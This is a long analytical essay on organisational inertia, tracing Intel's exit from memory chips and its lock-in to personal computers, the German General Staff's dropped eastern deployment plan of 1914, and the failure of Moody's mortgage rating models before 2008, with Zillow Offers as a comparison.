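By 1984, DRAMs made up only 5% of Intel's sales and consistently lost money. Intel could bear the losses while its other products sold well, but in the autumn of 1984 demand for all its chips collapsed.

Grove described the months that followed in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, which SKMurphy's *Andrew Grove on Recognizing Reality* (2022) quotes. Some managers wanted to build a gigantic factory for memory chips alone and fight the Japanese firms on cost. Others hoped to design something their rivals couldn't make, or to find a niche in special-purpose memories. They argued for almost a year. In mid-1985, Grove asked Moore, then chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that the new boss would get Intel out of memories, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves.

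Lécuyer dates the important step earlier, to November 1984, when Moore and Grove decided not to put Intel's newly developed one-megabit DRAM into production. They stopped investing in the technology altogether and announced a year later that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs. By this account, the famous conversation took place more than six months after Intel had given up on its next memory chip.

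Grove may have misremembered, or the two men may have found it easier to cancel a product than to say that Intel was leaving the business. The second explanation is believable because Grove wrote that even after talking to Moore, he could hardly get the words out in front of colleagues, since "Intel equaled memories in all of our minds". Leonard-Barton would have called this a problem of values, the hardest part of a capability to change.

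Intel could still have stayed in the memory business in November 1984, because it had a new chip and engineers who could improve it. But it had hardly any market share, and its factories couldn't compete on cost. Catching up would have meant spending heavily on a product that lost money, just as orders for everything else were falling. Intel soon could no longer afford that spending. It lost $200 million in 1986, by Lécuyer's account. It closed eight factories and laid off nearly 5,000 workers, more than a fifth of its staff.

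Many people had seen the exit coming. The DRAM managers knew they were losing capacity. According to Stanford GSB, the earliest hints came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had laughed at them. By the time the sales force told customers, most had already arranged to buy elsewhere, and some remarked that Intel had taken a long time. Top managers had the market share figures, yet many still thought of Intel as a memory company.

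### How the personal computer took hold

Grove became chief executive in 1987 and focused the whole company on microprocessors for personal computers. Over the next eleven years, Intel's annual revenue rose from $1.9 billion to more than $26 billion.

To describe the change, Burgelman distinguishes two kinds of project in a large firm. *Induced* projects follow from the official strategy. People lower in the firm start *autonomous* projects on their own, outside that strategy, and then have to persuade top management to adopt them. The microprocessor had developed outside Intel's official strategy, which was then focused on memory. Under Grove, Intel put nearly all its money and talent into induced projects to make faster processors for personal computers.

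Burgelman calls what followed *co-evolutionary lock-in*, in which a company and its market adapt to each other until the company's growth depends on that market and most of what it owns and knows is useful only there. In a talk in Paris, he explained how Intel got into this position through a series of sensible moves (Burgelman, 2006, *Entre dirigisme et décentralisation*).

The first decision was to become the only supplier of Intel's processors. Computer makers had always insisted on a second source for an important chip, so Intel had licensed its designs to competitors such as AMD. With the 386 processor, introduced in October 1985, Intel was far enough ahead to refuse. It could now set the price, but it also had to build all the capacity itself, and Burgelman estimated that a factory for a new generation of processors cost about $2 billion.

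Such a factory pays for itself only if customers buy the new generation of chips promptly. The computer makers IBM and Compaq were in no hurry to do so. Burgelman gives the example of the Pentium, which they thought they might adopt the following year. Intel had no competitor to fear, but it had become extremely dependent on a few companies that it could not control.

Intel then bypassed the computer makers and advertised its processors directly to computer users. The "Intel Inside" campaign, which began in April 1991, encouraged users to ask for Intel's processors by name. Burgelman puts its cost at around $500 million. Intel also began making the other chips on the motherboard, the main circuit board. This allowed a smaller firm such as Gateway to buy nearly everything from Intel and put it in a plastic case. If IBM and Compaq wanted to delay adopting the next processor, Gateway could sell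 it first.

Both moves worked, and both required large investments that would pay off only if people kept buying personal computers. Each move gave Intel more power over the market and more to lose if the market stopped growing. Burgelman summed this up as the price of domination being dependence. *Strategic Consequences of Co-evolutionary Lock-In* (Burgelman, 2008) relates the idea to path dependence. Intel's moves look most like complementarity effects, since the factories, advertising and motherboards were worth much more together than apart.

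Intel could still adapt within the personal computer market. When computers at half the usual price of about $2,000 began to sell well, Grove told his senior managers in 1997 that they had a phobia of cheap products. Six months later, Intel had the Celeron, a slower and much less expensive processor for personal computers.

### Four new businesses

Burgelman examined four attempts to start new businesses at Intel to learn how its focus on the personal computer affected everything else. One of them, the business in *chipsets* (the supporting chips on the motherboard), became part of the main strategy because it helped Intel sell its next processor whether or not the big computer makers cooperated.

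Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ProShare, a videoconferencing product for personal computers that almost nobody wanted. Grove wondered aloud why he was paying for it when, as some people believed at the time, he could have bought Cisco for a fifth of the money. Cisco made the equipment that directs traffic between computer networks, and it became one of the big winners of the internet boom.

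Frank Gill built up Intel's networking business but didn't manage to make it central to the company. Grove complained to him about proposals that were right on many points but wrong overall. A few years later, Gill's successor, Mark Christensen, persuaded Grove by telling him that big processors need big pipes, meaning that a fast processor is wasted unless data reaches it quickly. Grove agreed that Intel couldn't leave networking to another company. The business had changed little, but Christensen had presented it as a way to support processors.

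The fourth venture, Hood River, has left little trace outside Burgelman's own studies.

Grove came to support chipsets and networking because they seemed likely to help the processor business. Under this test, even a good proposal for a market that had no use for Intel's processors would have had trouble getting considered. Burgelman concluded that Intel's capacity to manage autonomous projects had "withered" during its most successful years.

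Four ventures at one company are weak evidence for so broad a conclusion. Most new businesses fail, and ProShare might have failed even at a firm with no dominant product. It is also an awkward example because Intel funded it generously, so its problem was a lack of buyers. The networking case is better evidence because the idea stalled for years and was approved only after someone changed the justification.

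*Breaking out of Strategy Vectors* (2010) observes that Burgelman's study also leaves open how a company escapes such dependence. In *Let Chaos Reign, Then Rein in Chaos*, Burgelman and Grove (2007) later proposed that long-lived firms need to alternate between periods when they let autonomous projects multiply and periods when leaders choose among them, though Grove's own tenure had heavily favored choosing.

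### How much was luck

Intel drifted out of memory chips into a better business, then became locked into the personal computer while following a deliberate strategy. The details of 1983 and 1984 don't support concluding from this that planners with a simple rule steer a company better than its executives do.

Intel's most profitable products in those years were EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. Microprocessors accounted for only about a third of sales. In the autumn of 1984, Japanese firms began to cut EPROM prices, which fell by 90% in nine months, and Intel ended up selling EPROMs at a loss. Under the margin rule, Intel had allocated capacity to whatever was most profitable at the time, which included EPROMs shortly before that business collapsed.

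Microprocessors turned out to be the better bet largely because the personal computer market boomed in the late 1980s, and computers built to IBM's design ran on Intel's processors. Had IBM designed its machine around another company's chip, textbooks might now use the same rule as a cautionary example of a company that deprived its most famous product of resources for the sake of monthly profits.

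The drift didn't rescue Intel by itself. Moore and Grove decided to make the 386 alone, against normal industry practice. They sued the Japanese firm NEC over its processors and, with other American companies, accused Japanese firms of selling EPROMs below cost, which contributed to a trade agreement in July 1986. They also put Craig Barrett in charge of the factories, and he spent the rest of the decade copying and then improving on Japanese methods. Lécuyer considers this reform necessary for the recovery. Moore and Grove also decided to stop making DRAMs, and the factory planners had made that exit much less painful than it would have been in 1975.

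Allocating factory capacity by margin has the same weakness as the manager's choice in the competency trap, because it compares what two products earn today. In the early 1980s, that comparison happened to favour microprocessors, which had a great future. Ten years later, it would have favoured expensive processors for personal computers over almost anything new, especially cheap chips for markets that did not yet exist. Intel's reluctance to make the Celeron suggests that this preference had become strong.

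Hindsight also affects how we judge the second episode. Revenue grew about fourteenfold under Grove, and an executive who had held back money from personal computers in 1990 in case telephones became important would have looked foolish for at least a decade. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, lock-in is a failure only if someone knew of a better alternative that was available to the company. The talk about buying Cisco comes closest to meeting that test, but missed acquisitions are always easy to identify afterward. Burgelman accepts that an evolutionary account like his can explain outcomes only after the fact.

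The two periods also differ in the alternatives Intel had, a comparison that depends less on how things turned out. When its DRAM business failed, Intel already had another business because it had let people develop microprocessors that were not in any plan. By 1998, it had far more money but fewer such alternatives. Whether leaders had made the earlier choices deliberately mattered less by then than whether another business was ready to take over.

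### Phones and AI chips

Intel turned down the chance to supply the processor for the first iPhone because, as The Innovation Show recounts, it didn't believe the phone would sell in large numbers. A company with no stake in computers could have made the same bad forecast. But Intel had also spent twenty years making chips faster for machines that plug into the wall, while a phone needs a chip that uses little power. By the mid-2010s, Intel was still a minor supplier of phone and tablet chips, and processors based on designs from the British company Arm dominated the market.

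Dependence on the personal computer explains less about Intel's weakness in AI chips, because Nvidia also grew up in that market, selling graphics chips for personal computers, and still succeeded in AI. Intel acknowledged in October 2024 that its Gaudi AI chips would miss their sales target of $500 million for the year, while Nvidia was selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* blames manufacturing for Intel's decline. Intel and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC both planned to begin volume production with a new generation of technology called 10nm in 2016. TSMC chose a less ambitious version and delivered it on time. Intel tried several difficult techniques at once, too few of its chips worked, and it needed three years to fix the process. Competitors whose chips were made by TSMC, such as AMD, could then offer better products.

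Missing the phone business may have worsened Intel's manufacturing problems. TSMC made enormous numbers of phone chips, which gave it income and practice that Intel might otherwise have had. If so, lock-in and poor manufacturing were parts of the same decline, as they had been in DRAMs. But an overambitious design could have failed however many phone customers Intel had.

Intel has since turned to outsiders for money. In August 2025 the United States government agreed to take a stake of about 10%, and a month later Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. As part of the Nvidia deal, Intel agreed to build personal computer processors that include Nvidia's graphics technology.

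## The German mobilisation plan of 1914

On the evening of 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II tried to change Germany's war plan, and his most senior general told him that the army could not do what he wanted.

Germany lay between France and Russia, which had been allies since the 1890s, and its army was too small to attack both at once. The Great General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, therefore intended to defeat France within weeks and then move most of the army east against Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen developed this idea as chief of the General Staff between 1891 and 1905. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, altered it and was still chief when war began.

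### Moving an army by rail

Mobilisation turned a peacetime army into a wartime one. Reservists left their jobs and reported to their units, which collected weapons, wagons and horses. Trains then carried the completed units to assembly areas near a border, a stage planners called the *Aufmarsch*, or deployment. A mobilisation plan assigned these tasks to numbered days, and the deployment depended on a railway timetable.

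*The Backbone of Total War Trains in WW1* (2017) reports that 11,100 trains carried 3.1 million soldiers and 860,000 horses to the front in the first three weeks. Germany mobilised 26 regular army corps and 13 reserve corps. *The Railways of August 1914* (2014) quotes the popular historian Barbara Tuchman, who wrote that a single army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies. The planners even worked out how many axles would cross a given bridge at a given time.

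*Railroads During Mobilization* reports that a train crossed the Hohenzollern bridge at Cologne every ten minutes. At that rate, the 280 trains of one corps would occupy a bridge for nearly two days. To reroute the corps, an officer had to find two free days on every line along the new route, and new slots for anything he displaced. He also had to get the empty cars back for the next corps and make sure gunners did not arrive long before their guns.

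The staff updated the schedules every year, and even a modest revision took a long time. Trains averaged only 30 kilometres an hour, which left slack for breakdowns. In the autumn of 1913, the railway department began recalculating the timetable for 40 kilometres an hour, but *Railroads Mobilization* notes that the new version was not ready in August 1914.

Soldiers had practised boarding and leaving the trains, and the preparation worked so well that when war broke out Wilhelm Groener, who ran the military railways, had almost nothing to do. Moving the army west was one of the most impressive capabilities of any organisation at the time.

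### How the eastern plan lapsed

For several years, the General Staff also kept a plan for sending most of the army east. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) publishes the surviving deployment plans. The eastern schedule for 1911–12 covered a war in which France stayed neutral. Four armies would go to the Russian border, while the remaining troops waited in their garrisons, ready to form three armies in the west if France joined in. This plan was slower than the western one because the eastern railways were so overstretched that one of the four armies would not be ready to move until the 23rd day.

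In April 1913, the staff stopped updating the plan for a large eastern deployment, which survived only as a study. The schedule for 1913–14 contained a single deployment, with seven armies in the west and one in the east. If Russia alone declared war, German diplomats would have to force France to say where it stood. The 1914–15 schedule also ruled out mobilising only part of the army, because the preparations of all the corps depended on one another, a complementarity effect on a very large scale.

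In a chapter of the same volume, the historian Annika Mombauer explains that Moltke thought the eastern plan had become pointless because it assumed France would stay neutral. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan in 1905, and its alliance with France had grown closer. Moltke no longer believed that Germany could fight one without also fighting the other, and wrote that "both would mobilize simultaneously".

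According to Mombauer, Georg von Waldersee, a general who said he had helped to draw up the deployment plan, gave another reason for dropping the eastern one in an account dated September 1914. He wrote that the staff had hoped to prevent politicians from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the chance of the war it wanted in the west. Waldersee was only one officer, and Moltke may not have shared this hope. But Waldersee wrote within weeks of the events and had no obvious reason to invent a motive that reflected so badly on the staff.

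The staff therefore chose to end the eastern plan, unlike the gradual shift of factory space at Intel, and they may have done so to leave politicians without a choice. They still did it through ordinary staff work, and nobody had to forbid a war against Russia alone. The plan would go out of date as the army and the railways changed, so the officers could get rid of it by leaving its update out of the year's work.

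Another of Moltke's changes closed an option more indirectly. Schlieffen had planned to march through the Netherlands as well as Belgium, but Moltke wanted to keep the Dutch neutral so that Germany could keep trading through their country if Britain imposed a blockade. Two armies of about 600,000 men then had to pass through a narrow gap near the Belgian fortress of Liège, so his staff planned to seize Liège in a surprise attack on the night after the fourth day of mobilisation. The German government would give Belgium until six in the evening of the second day to say whether it would let the troops through.

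The raid left "no room for political solutions", according to 1914-1918-online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016). Moltke had given up the days in which diplomats might have prevented the war in order to keep a trade route open if the war was long. Mombauer adds that Moltke's colleagues did not necessarily see this as a drawback.

### What the Kaiser and the chancellor knew

The Kaiser and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew that the army intended to attack France first. During the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09, the Kaiser said that Germany would have to take Paris before marching on Moscow. In December 1912, Moltke wrote to the chancellor that an offensive against France would require Germany to violate Belgian neutrality.

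The German historian Gerhard Ritter argued in the 1950s that military technique had triumphed over statesmanship. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, objects that the political leaders explicitly approved the plans and voluntarily submitted to the army's authority. The two views are fairly similar, because Ritter also put most of the blame on the politicians, for accepting Schlieffen's plan without discussing its political consequences.

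It is less clear whether anyone told the two men plainly that the eastern plan had lapsed. A chancellor could read that France came first and still suppose that the army had another plan in reserve, as the Kaiser apparently did in August 1914. Only the Kaiser had authority over both the generals and the ministers. Stein points out that no other body coordinated military and political planning, and that the role completely overwhelmed the Kaiser.

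### The evening of 1 August

*The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the mobilisation order, which carries the names of the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg and sets 2 August as the first day of mobilisation. Moltke had already left with the order when news arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, who believed that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, had offered to keep France out of the war.

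The Kaiser was delighted and called Moltke back. According to HistoryNet, he announced that they could now fight Russia alone and simply march the whole army east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions. He said the army would reach the east as "a disorganized mob of armed men" without supplies, and that the existing arrangements had taken a year of work. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

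These lines come from Moltke's own account, so they call for some caution. His widow published his papers in 1922, when Germans were arguing bitterly over who had caused the war. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* calls the edition "thoroughly unreliable" because the widow chose what to include and altered some of it.

However, telegrams from that evening support the main point. In Tuchman's account, which Weapons and Warfare reprints, the Kaiser told King George V that "technical reasons" prevented him from countermanding the mobilisation. He said that if France offered to stay neutral and British forces guaranteed it, he would not attack France and would use his troops elsewhere. His government also promised not to cross the French border before seven in the evening on 3 August. This required no change to the army's plans, since it was not due to cross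 before then. The Kaiser seems by then to have accepted that the army would first assemble in the west.

Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey, who had made no such offer, and the Kaiser told Moltke to carry on with the original plan. German troops marched into Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war the same day.

### Could the trains have gone east?

General Hermann von Staab, who had headed the General Staff's railway department, took Moltke's account as an insult to his old department when it appeared. He replied in 1925 with a short book, *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts"). According to Tuchman, he calculated that if the railway staff had received notice on 1 August, they could have moved four of the seven western armies to the Russian front by 15 August, leaving three to face France.

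Tuchman was persuaded that the plan could have been altered. Peter Tsouras, writing for HistoryNet, agrees and faults Moltke for not asking the railway department before he answered. But Tsouras mistakenly puts Staab in charge of the railways in 1914, when Groener held the job. A reader whose summary of the book appears on Weapons and Warfare was less impressed. The key chapter is about 25 pages long and argues in general terms, without details of the actual eastern plan. It seems mainly intended to clear the railway department of blame.

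The old plan's schedule for 1911–12 can be used to check Staab's date because it has the same split of four armies in the east and three in the west. Under it, the regular corps of one eastern army would be ready to march on the 16th day, and another army on the 23rd, which in 1914 would have been 17 and 24 August. Staab was therefore claiming that the railways could have improvised a faster deployment than the staff had been able to plan three years earlier. His date of 15 August looks optimistic, even though railways may have improved in the meantime and troops can arrive some days before they are ready to march.

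Moltke's flat refusal also looks exaggerated, because the main movement west had not begun on the evening of 1 August. The railways still ran on peacetime timetables for the first two days, according to a 1935 military article reproduced in Raúl M's *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*. The main troop trains were not due to leave until the evening of the fifth day. Groener's staff would have had about five days to draw up new timetables, using the study and whatever remained of the old eastern plan. That gave them some time, though very little for a department that had spent most of a year on a faster timetable without finishing it.

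The army could also have gone west first and then turned round, since the General Staff already intended to send most of its troops east by rail after beating France. A Kaiser willing to wait some weeks and accept considerable confusion could still have sent the army against Russia. But he could no longer have a quick and orderly deployment there, which the staff could have kept available by updating a second plan each year.

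Moltke also had a military objection. France had ordered its own mobilisation that afternoon, and he told the Kaiser that France and Germany could not stay at peace while both were mobilised. If he was right, three armies would have had to hold the western border. His own staff had planned for this danger in the schedule for 1911–12.

The Kaiser was badly placed to judge any of this, because he could not check a timetable himself and the man advising him preferred the existing plan. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, relied on similar advice that summer. The head of his railway office said that the lines could not cope with suddenly halting the deployment against Serbia and redirecting a whole army. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, describes this as a plausible argument for a general who knew that his supreme commander wanted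 to defeat Serbia first. The railway officer may well have been right, but his objection was also convenient because it supported the existing preference for defeating Serbia first.

### Whether a second plan would have mattered

After the attack on France failed, some Germans thought that the country should have stayed on the defensive in the west. The politician Matthias Erzberger recalled that Moltke had admitted within six months that attacking France first was a mistake. The historian Hans Delbrück argued after the war that a defensive strategy would have made the march through Belgium unnecessary. Britain might then have stayed neutral, or at least entered the war later, as *Hans Delbrück über den deutschen Aufmarsch von 1914* reports.

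A ready eastern plan would probably have made no difference on 1 August. Grey had offered nothing, and once the Kaiser learned this he went back to the western plan without being forced. Leaders who wanted to fight France would also have had little use for an eastern plan. Moltke had been pressing for war for years, and in December 1912 he said of it, "the sooner, the better". Mombauer concludes that Moltke did more to push Germany into war than historians had assumed.

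The missing plan mattered more in the last days of July, when Germany's leaders were deciding how to respond to Russia's mobilisation. Mombauer thinks the lack of alternatives significantly reduced their political and military options. Stein similarly finds that the 1913 cancellation made it impossible in practice to fight Russia without first fighting France. A chancellor who wanted to threaten Russia with the army could order only one mobilisation, and it included an attack on Liège within days.

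## Moody's mortgage rating models before 2008

Moody's, an American company that rates how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, kept updating its mortgage models, whereas the German General Staff had let its eastern plan lapse. Yet in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to thousands of securities that it later had to downgrade. The models took in new economic data every quarter, so people might have expected them to keep up with the housing market, much as they now expect AI systems that run operations to keep up with changing conditions.

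In *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser reconstructed what happened, mainly from the records of two official inquiries into the 2008 financial crisis. Those records were mostly sworn testimony, interviews with 19 current and former Moody's employees, and more than 600 pages of internal documents. The emails from the time are better evidence than the testimony and interviews, because witnesses looking back on a disaster have reasons to present their own part in it well.

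### From a list of mortgages to a rating

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a share of the payments on thousands of home loans. A bank pools the loans and divides the claims on the pool into slices called tranches. The top tranche is paid first, and the bottom one takes the first losses. Even subprime loans, which went to borrowers with weak credit, could therefore back bonds with the same rating as the safest companies.

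For each pool, the bank sent Moody's a loan tape, a spreadsheet that listed every mortgage with details such as the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the house's value. An analyst ran the tape through a model to calculate the pool's expected loss and the much larger loss that the top tranche would have to survive to earn a triple-A rating. The analyst discussed the deal with the bank and made a recommendation to a committee, which voted on the rating. Moody's then ran an updated tape to check that the loans had not changed, published the rating and monitored the loans afterwards.

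Suppose a pool contains $100 million of loans and the top tranche must be able to survive a loss of $20 million. The bank can then sell $80 million of triple-A bonds, and investors in the lower tranches bear the first $20 million of losses. If the model's figure were $25 million instead, the bank could sell only $75 million. Investors accept less interest on triple-A bonds than on any others, so the bank wants the required protection to be as small as possible.

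Some investors could buy only triple-A securities, and regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated ones, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Yet Moody's did not review individual loans, so its ratings could be no more reliable than the information on the tape.

### Three models in ten years

Moody's introduced its first model for these securities in 1996, using loan records from 1987 to 1992. Analysts turned its output into an estimate for the whole pool and compared the result with pools they had already rated.

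In 2003 Moody's introduced a model called Moody's Mortgage Metrics, or M3, after three years of development. M3 drew on data from more than 500,000 large loans to borrowers with good credit. It simulated how each loan in a pool would perform, quarter by quarter, in 1,250 economic scenarios with different paths for interest rates, unemployment and house prices. Moody's wrote that year that it was leaving most of the decision about a pool's protection against losses to the model.

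Moody's began developing M3 Subprime in 2004 and started using it in the autumn of 2006, after the housing market had peaked. The model drew on data from about two million subprime loans made over ten years.

The mortgage market changed faster than Moody's models did. Omidvar and colleagues report that subprime lending grew from $160 billion in 2000 to $520 billion in 2004. The share of mortgages that required little or no documentation of the borrower's finances rose from around 2% in the early 2000s to more than 27% between 2004 and 2007.

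### How a changing model failed to adapt

Omidvar and colleagues call the result *dynamic inertia*. An organisation keeps changing its routine in response to events, but the changes are too small or leave the outdated parts unchanged. They found four mechanisms behind it at Moody's.

In *bounded retheorization*, people adjust a model without rethinking the theory behind it. Between 2004 and 2006, the developers of M3 Subprime modified M3, which was built for prime mortgages, but kept its simulated economy. Roger Stein, who worked on the model, explained that unemployment in Texas is the same for prime and subprime mortgages. That is true, but it treats the economy as separate from the loans. If easy subprime lending was helping to push house prices up, a halt in lending could bring them down, and a model that reused M3's simulated economy would probably miss this.

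Omidvar and colleagues go further and say that Moody's extrapolated subprime losses from the records of prime loans. That claim is hard to reconcile with the two million subprime loans they report, so the borrowed economy is the better-supported example.

*Sedimentation of assumptions* means that people stop questioning what they once assumed about a model's inputs. In 2003 Moody's wrote that, thanks to better technology, lenders serving borrowers with good credit were producing "pool after pool of loans with virtually identical aggregate risk characteristics". As other lenders stopped asking for proof of income, Moody's kept trusting the loan data it received. David Teicher of Moody's recalled that before 2007 staff had not thought they needed data from independent checks on the loans. Jerome Fons, a managing director, sat on a senior committee that might have been expected to discuss the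 decline in lending standards, but he said nobody ever raised it.

*Simulation of the unknown future* means relying on the model to anticipate change. M3 started each simulation from recent economic data and used the results for each quarter to calculate the next. New data changed the simulations' starting point but not the rules for calculating later quarters. During a boom, each update probably started the simulations from a stronger market.

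The rules reflected past house prices, which had fallen in individual states but not across the whole country. A pool with loans from many states looked safe because steady payments in some states would offset losses in others. Jay Siegel, a manager who had helped develop the model, later put the national fall in prices at 38% and admitted that it was worse than the model's statistics had allowed for. Stein had warned colleagues in a 2006 email that if they did not fix the simulation, the models would become increasingly inconsistent.

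*Specialized compartmentalization* divides the work so that nobody is responsible for the whole. Mathematicians built the models and rating committees used them, but Siegel said few people understood how the models worked. In 2007, an employee complained by email that committee chairs gave different figures for how much extra protection a bond needed to move up to triple-A, ranging from 10% to a third of the bond's size. In another email that year, Moody's acknowledged to Citigroup that M3 Subprime had produced a less favourable result for one of the bank's deals than the committee had agreed on. Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches less than a year later.

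The Citigroup deal is evidence against blaming the algorithm, because the model was stricter than the people using it. The timing also weakens that explanation. M3 Subprime was not introduced until the autumn of 2006, so Moody's must have rated most of that year's subprime securities without it. Until the end of that year, committees relied mainly on comparing a new pool with earlier pools from the same lender.

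These comparisons may have done as much harm as the simulations. Committees used each rating they approved as a reference point for the next, so a lender whose standards slipped a little each time could keep its rating as long as no pool looked very different from the one before. This process can reinforce itself without a computer, and Sydow and colleagues require such a self-reinforcing mechanism before they call something path dependence.

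### The downgrades

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share*, 2010), an average of more than thirty per working day.

The New York Times (2008) traced the ratings of one mortgage security, which Goldman Sachs had assembled from $338 million of second mortgages to risky borrowers. On 17 August 2006, Moody's rated its safest slice triple-A. Eight months later, Moody's warned investors that it might lower the rating. It cut the slice to the lowest investment-grade rating in August 2007 and to junk in December.

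In July 2007, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities from 2006, and three months later it downgraded another 2,506 tranches worth $33.4 billion. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in its conclusions, gives the 83% figure only for securities rated in 2006 and says only that the downgrades came "ultimately", but Omidvar and colleagues apply it to top-rated mortgage securities in general and date it to mid-2008. Across all structured securities, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been triple-A (Benmelech and Dlugosz 2009, *The Credit Rating Crisis*).

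A downgrade is a change of opinion about a security's risk, and actual losses were smaller than these figures suggest. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarises work by the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, who traced payments on mortgage securities issued without government backing. Total losses up to the end of 2013 came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and triple-A subprime securities did well compared with other parts of the market. These results are a partial defence of the models, but Moody's meant a triple-A mortgage security to be about as safe as a triple-A company's bond, and investors who relied on the rating in 2006 did not get that level of safety.

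Each rating was an operating decision that limited what Moody's could do later. Before the bonds were sold, Moody's could demand more protection for investors or decline to rate the deal. Once investors owned the bonds, it could only downgrade them, and the downgrade itself caused losses because so many rules and contracts depended on the rating.

Some employees had seen trouble coming while that choice was still open. Emails from 2006 and early 2007, which Senate investigators obtained from Moody's and its competitor Standard & Poor's, showed that staff knew about the problems in housing well before the July downgrades (Insurance Journal, 2011). One compared the situation to watching a hurricane move up from Florida. But Nicolas Weill, who led the team monitoring these securities, said that in early 2007 Moody's still believed the securities had enough protection (*Testimony of Nicolas Weill*,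 2010).

In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay $864 million to settle claims by the federal government, 21 states and the District of Columbia over its inflated ratings, according to Warwick Business School.

### Who paid for the ratings

The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings. Moody's earned its fee only if the bank accepted its rating, and a bank that didn't like the rating could go to Standard & Poor's or Fitch. In the illustration above, an agency that asked for $25 million of protection would lose the deal to one that asked for $20 million. On this view, Moody's didn't adapt its models because doing so would have lost it business.

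Several former employees supported this explanation in interviews and testimony quoted in *The Madness*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. Gary Witt, a former team manager at Moody's, said that banks threatened to take their business elsewhere "all of the time". Team managers' goals included revenue, market coverage and ratings quality, but ratings quality was the only one that Moody's could not measure when it set their pay. Moody's used to take six weeks or more to rate a *CDO*, a security made from tranches of other securities. Eric Kolchinsky, who oversaw such ratings, recalled a deal that bankers submitted with only three or four days for the review. He thought they knew that Moody's was too concerned about market share to refuse.

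Froeba (2010), a former senior vice president, said senior management had imposed a "cultural revolution" at Moody's. By his account, analysts had feared giving a wrong rating but came to fear being singled out for losing business. Moody's president, Brian Clarkson, and its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, denied that the company put market share before accuracy.

In a memo of October 2007, Moody's chief credit officer, Andrew Kimball, wrote that years of success with mortgage securities might have led managers "to merely fine-tune the existing system". This is close to Levitt and March's competency trap. The same memo said that in some sectors accurate ratings lost an agency business, because banks chose the agency that demanded the least protection. The commission concluded that inertia and competition together may have discouraged Moody's from building new models.

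A third explanation is that almost everyone was wrong about house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that borrowers and investors acted sensibly given beliefs that turned out to be too optimistic, and that the facts contradict the popular story of insiders deceiving outsiders. If they are right, Moody's could have designed a new model from scratch and still made the same mistake.

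The cases in which committees overruled the model could help separate the effects of inertia from those of competition. If commercial pressure mattered as well as outdated assumptions, the exceptions should favour the banks that brought the most business, or deals where another agency had offered easier terms. The Citigroup exception favoured the bank, but Siegel also described committees that regularly required more protection than the model calculated when they distrusted a lender. A count across several hundred deals would be far more informative than these two examples, but it may be impossible because the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, found that Moody's had not kept records of how it rated most deals.

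There is some evidence that competition between agencies inflated ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks shopped around and used the most generous rating. But shopping can inflate ratings even when every agency is honest, because if agencies make innocent errors in different directions, the bank will publish the rating that errs in its favour.

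The insurance company AIG sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities, so it stood to lose its own money if they failed. Some of its staff examined the underlying loans in 2005, and by early 2006 they had persuaded their managers to stop selling protection on subprime securities, partly because lending standards were getting worse. AIG still completed the deals it had in progress and later needed a government rescue. But its staff had found a reason to worry about loans that Moody's was rating more than a year before Moody's mass downgrades.

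Competition seems to explain why Moody's had so little interest in looking for bad news, while the four mechanisms explain how its staff could work hard on the models without finding much. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a similar remark from inside Moody's that the errors made the firm look incompetent, or as if it had sold out for revenue, or a bit of both.

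### Zillow Offers

In their article for Warwick Business School, Omidvar and colleagues compare Moody's with Zillow, an American property website. In 2018 Zillow launched Zillow Offers, which used its pricing algorithm to decide what to pay for houses that it planned to renovate and resell at a profit. This went fairly well until 2021, when the market became more volatile and the algorithm did not adjust. In the fourth quarter of that year, Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on every house it sold, and the total write-down was $881 million, according to the article.

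Zillow announced in early November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It kept its website. Most of the fourth-quarter losses came after the decision and so can't have caused it, but the company had already reported heavy losses for the third quarter.

Moody's got feedback more slowly than Zillow, which could compare its algorithm's estimate with a sale price within months. Moody's had to wait for borrowers to default, and the boom delayed this because borrowers who couldn't keep up the payments could refinance or sell the house. Stein explained that a loan the borrower pays off early can't default. Impairments, cases in which mortgage securities failed to pay investors as promised, fell from 34 in 2003 to 24 in 2004, while subprime lending was growing rapidly. They reached 1,504 in 2007.

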